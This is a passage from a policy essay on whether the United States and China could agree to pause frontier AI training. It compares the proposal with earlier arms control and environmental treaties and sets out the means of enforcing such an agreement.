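Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings on AI, demand documents from companies and decide which bills reach a vote. They could bring up the Sanders–Casar bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote.

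Congress could have more influence through measures that a reluctant president might sign. It could fund research on verification, which would be useful whether or not the country paused. It could also pass a limit on training that would take effect only once China had verifiably adopted the same one. Such a law would answer Trump's main objection to slowing down and give China a specific limit to match.

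A pause that depended on one president's signature might not outlast that president's time in office. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after negotiating it, and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Plan A's date for a US-Chinese agreement, 2029, falls in the next president's term, and China would have to consider whether the president after that would also keep to it.

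### What made earlier agreements hold or fail

Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argued in Transformer that governments have agreed on contentious issues before, citing the nuclear de-escalation treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He is right that rivals can agree on dangerous technology, but the conditions that helped them are only partly present for AI.

#### Nuclear weapons

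In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is part of the reason there aren't more. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also had an ally's nuclear protection, which reduced their need for a bomb.

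Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were far from perfect. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers, but each country could decide whether to accept them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

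The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a flawed model for a pause because it let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and mainly restrained everyone else, whereas a pause would have to restrain the leading AI powers first. Model weights are also harder to control than nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to make, because a thief can copy them in hours.

Lord Hunt's Cold War example is closer, because the two strongest powers limited themselves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. A US-Chinese pause could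 likewise fail if a member cheated or an outsider kept advancing. It would also be harder to sustain, because AI has commercial value that the missiles lacked.

#### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union exploited this for years. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies and armies could make the same argument against inspections of their data centres. The ban has probably survived because most armies see little use for germ weapons, which are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that releases them. A ban on frontier AI would not have this advantage, because armies and businesses both want the technology.

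The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and had the support of the chemical industry, which helped design inspections that would protect its secrets. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, so countries that stay out lose some trade. Chemical companies could accept these rules because weapons were a tiny part of their business, whereas a pause would stop the core business of frontier AI companies.

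Inspection did not guarantee enforcement either. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. International investigators found it responsible for several attacks, but Russia used its Security Council veto to end one of the investigations. The convention's members imposed their main penalty in 2021, when they suspended Syria's right to vote in their meetings.

#### The ozone layer

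The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. Every UN member has joined it, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it originally covered. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply. The protocol did this by restricting trade with non-members, giving poorer countries later deadlines and creating a fund to cover their costs.

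The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. The US government calculated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would bring the United States benefits well above the costs, even if no other country followed. Manufacturers were developing substitutes to sell instead. Scientists in other countries could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, which they can't do with a secret AI training run. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

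A pause could still use incentives like the protocol's. Members could share chips and access to existing models with countries that joined, which would address the complaint that a pause shuts poorer countries out. But the leading powers would need a substitute for what they gave up, and specialised AI tools would probably replace only part of the expected profits and none of the military advantage.

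### The autonomous weapons talks

Negotiations on autonomous weapons are the closest test of whether the major powers will accept binding limits on AI. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide how to proceed.

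By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate one within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that the effort failed on 21 November after an all-night session could not overcome Russia's objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

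The conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. After twelve years of talks, they have not begun to negotiate a treaty, and the same countries can block the next step. A day earlier, Bessent had celebrated the understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The US government was apparently willing to endorse human control in principle but not to start writing a law on it.

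A pause has two advantages over a ban on autonomous weapons. It would need fewer members, because almost any army could use autonomous weapons but only a few countries can train frontier models. It would also be easier to inspect, because the largest data centres are hard to hide, whereas inspectors would struggle to tell from the outside whether a drone can fire by itself. But a pause would require governments to give up better AI for every purpose, while a weapons ban would require armies to give up only one way of using AI.

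### Means of enforcement

Once an agreement existed, governments would have five main ways to enforce it.

| Means | Who could use it | Where it could work | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic criminal law | Any government with developers on its territory | Companies and researchers within its reach | Projects that the government itself runs; developers abroad |
| Export controls on chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Countries that cannot make advanced chips | The United States, and eventually China; anyone with enough chips already |
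| Trade penalties | Large markets, such as the United States, the EU and China | Companies with foreign customers; small trading countries | Military projects; powers that can retaliate |
| Security Council action | Nine of the Council's 15 members, if no permanent member objects | Countries without a powerful friend | The five permanent members and their allies |
| Force | A few military powers | Known sites in a weak country | Nuclear-armed countries; hidden sites and copied models |

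Everyday enforcement would rely mostly on domestic criminal law, which can deter people as well as companies. In 2019 a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after he created the first gene-edited babies, and few researchers have shown any wish to follow him. A frontier training run needs hundreds of skilled people and a great deal of electricity, so a government could very probably stop one in its own country, but the danger is that a government might not want to.

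The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it does so to stay ahead, not to enforce a common limit. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind", Reuters reported. If he is right, the controls still constrain China for now, but they also give it a reason to stop depending on foreign chips.

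The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls if China joined a pause. That would be a valuable reward, but it would make the pause harder to keep. In Gan's model, giving the follower as much compute as the leader would cut the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring it from breaking the pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Negotiators could reduce this risk by allowing extra chips only in data centres that inspectors already monitored.

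Trade penalties work best on companies. A group of countries could bar a developer that broke the limits from selling its services to their citizens, which would put pressure on any developer that needed the revenue to pay for its chips. Governments are harder to pressure. Sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 damaged its economy without ending the war. The United States and China can also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of the rare earths that many industries need.

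The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test and tightened them several times, but the tests continued. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. The Council could not enforce rules against the United States or China, but it might help with everyone else. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every country to ban unlicensed frontier training by private developers. The permanent members might accept it because it would not restrict their own governments.

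Military force has the worst record as a means of enforcement. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Bombs could destroy a data centre, but not copies of its models stored elsewhere. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe a pause is supposed to prevent.

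None of the five means would work well against the United States or China. Each could be held to an agreement mainly by the threat that, if it cheated, the other would start racing again. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

### Whether a small group could begin

A pause could start without every country, as long as the right ones joined. Gan cites research finding that rivals cooperate more easily when few countries are involved and they share a large stake. An agreement between just the United States and China would meet both conditions. MIRI's draft treaty would start with those two, which would then have to persuade other countries to join. They would have most of the means to do so, including chips, markets and access to existing models.

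A group of countries without the two leaders could not pause frontier AI development, because very little of it happens in those countries. Countries tried something similar with landmines. When talks under the conventional weapons treaty produced only weak rules, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban outside it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the ban in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared an attack by Russia.

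Smaller powers could still prepare for an agreement by developing common tests, trying out inspections on their own data centres and requiring foreign developers to report incidents before selling to their citizens. The Paris Call's signatories have promised some of this work, but neither leading government has signed. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more leverage because chipmakers everywhere depend on their machines, memory or factories. Together they could slow the growth of compute in both leading countries. But all four rely on the United States for their security, so they would be unlikely to try this if it objected.

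Negotiators could also write the treaty so that no country had to pause before the others. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A pause could similarly start once countries with, say, 90% of frontier compute had joined and inspectors were in place. Until then, a country that had ratified would give up nothing. The threshold would have to require the United States and China to join without giving many other countries a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries. It is still not in force thirty years later because it lacks ratification by nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia.
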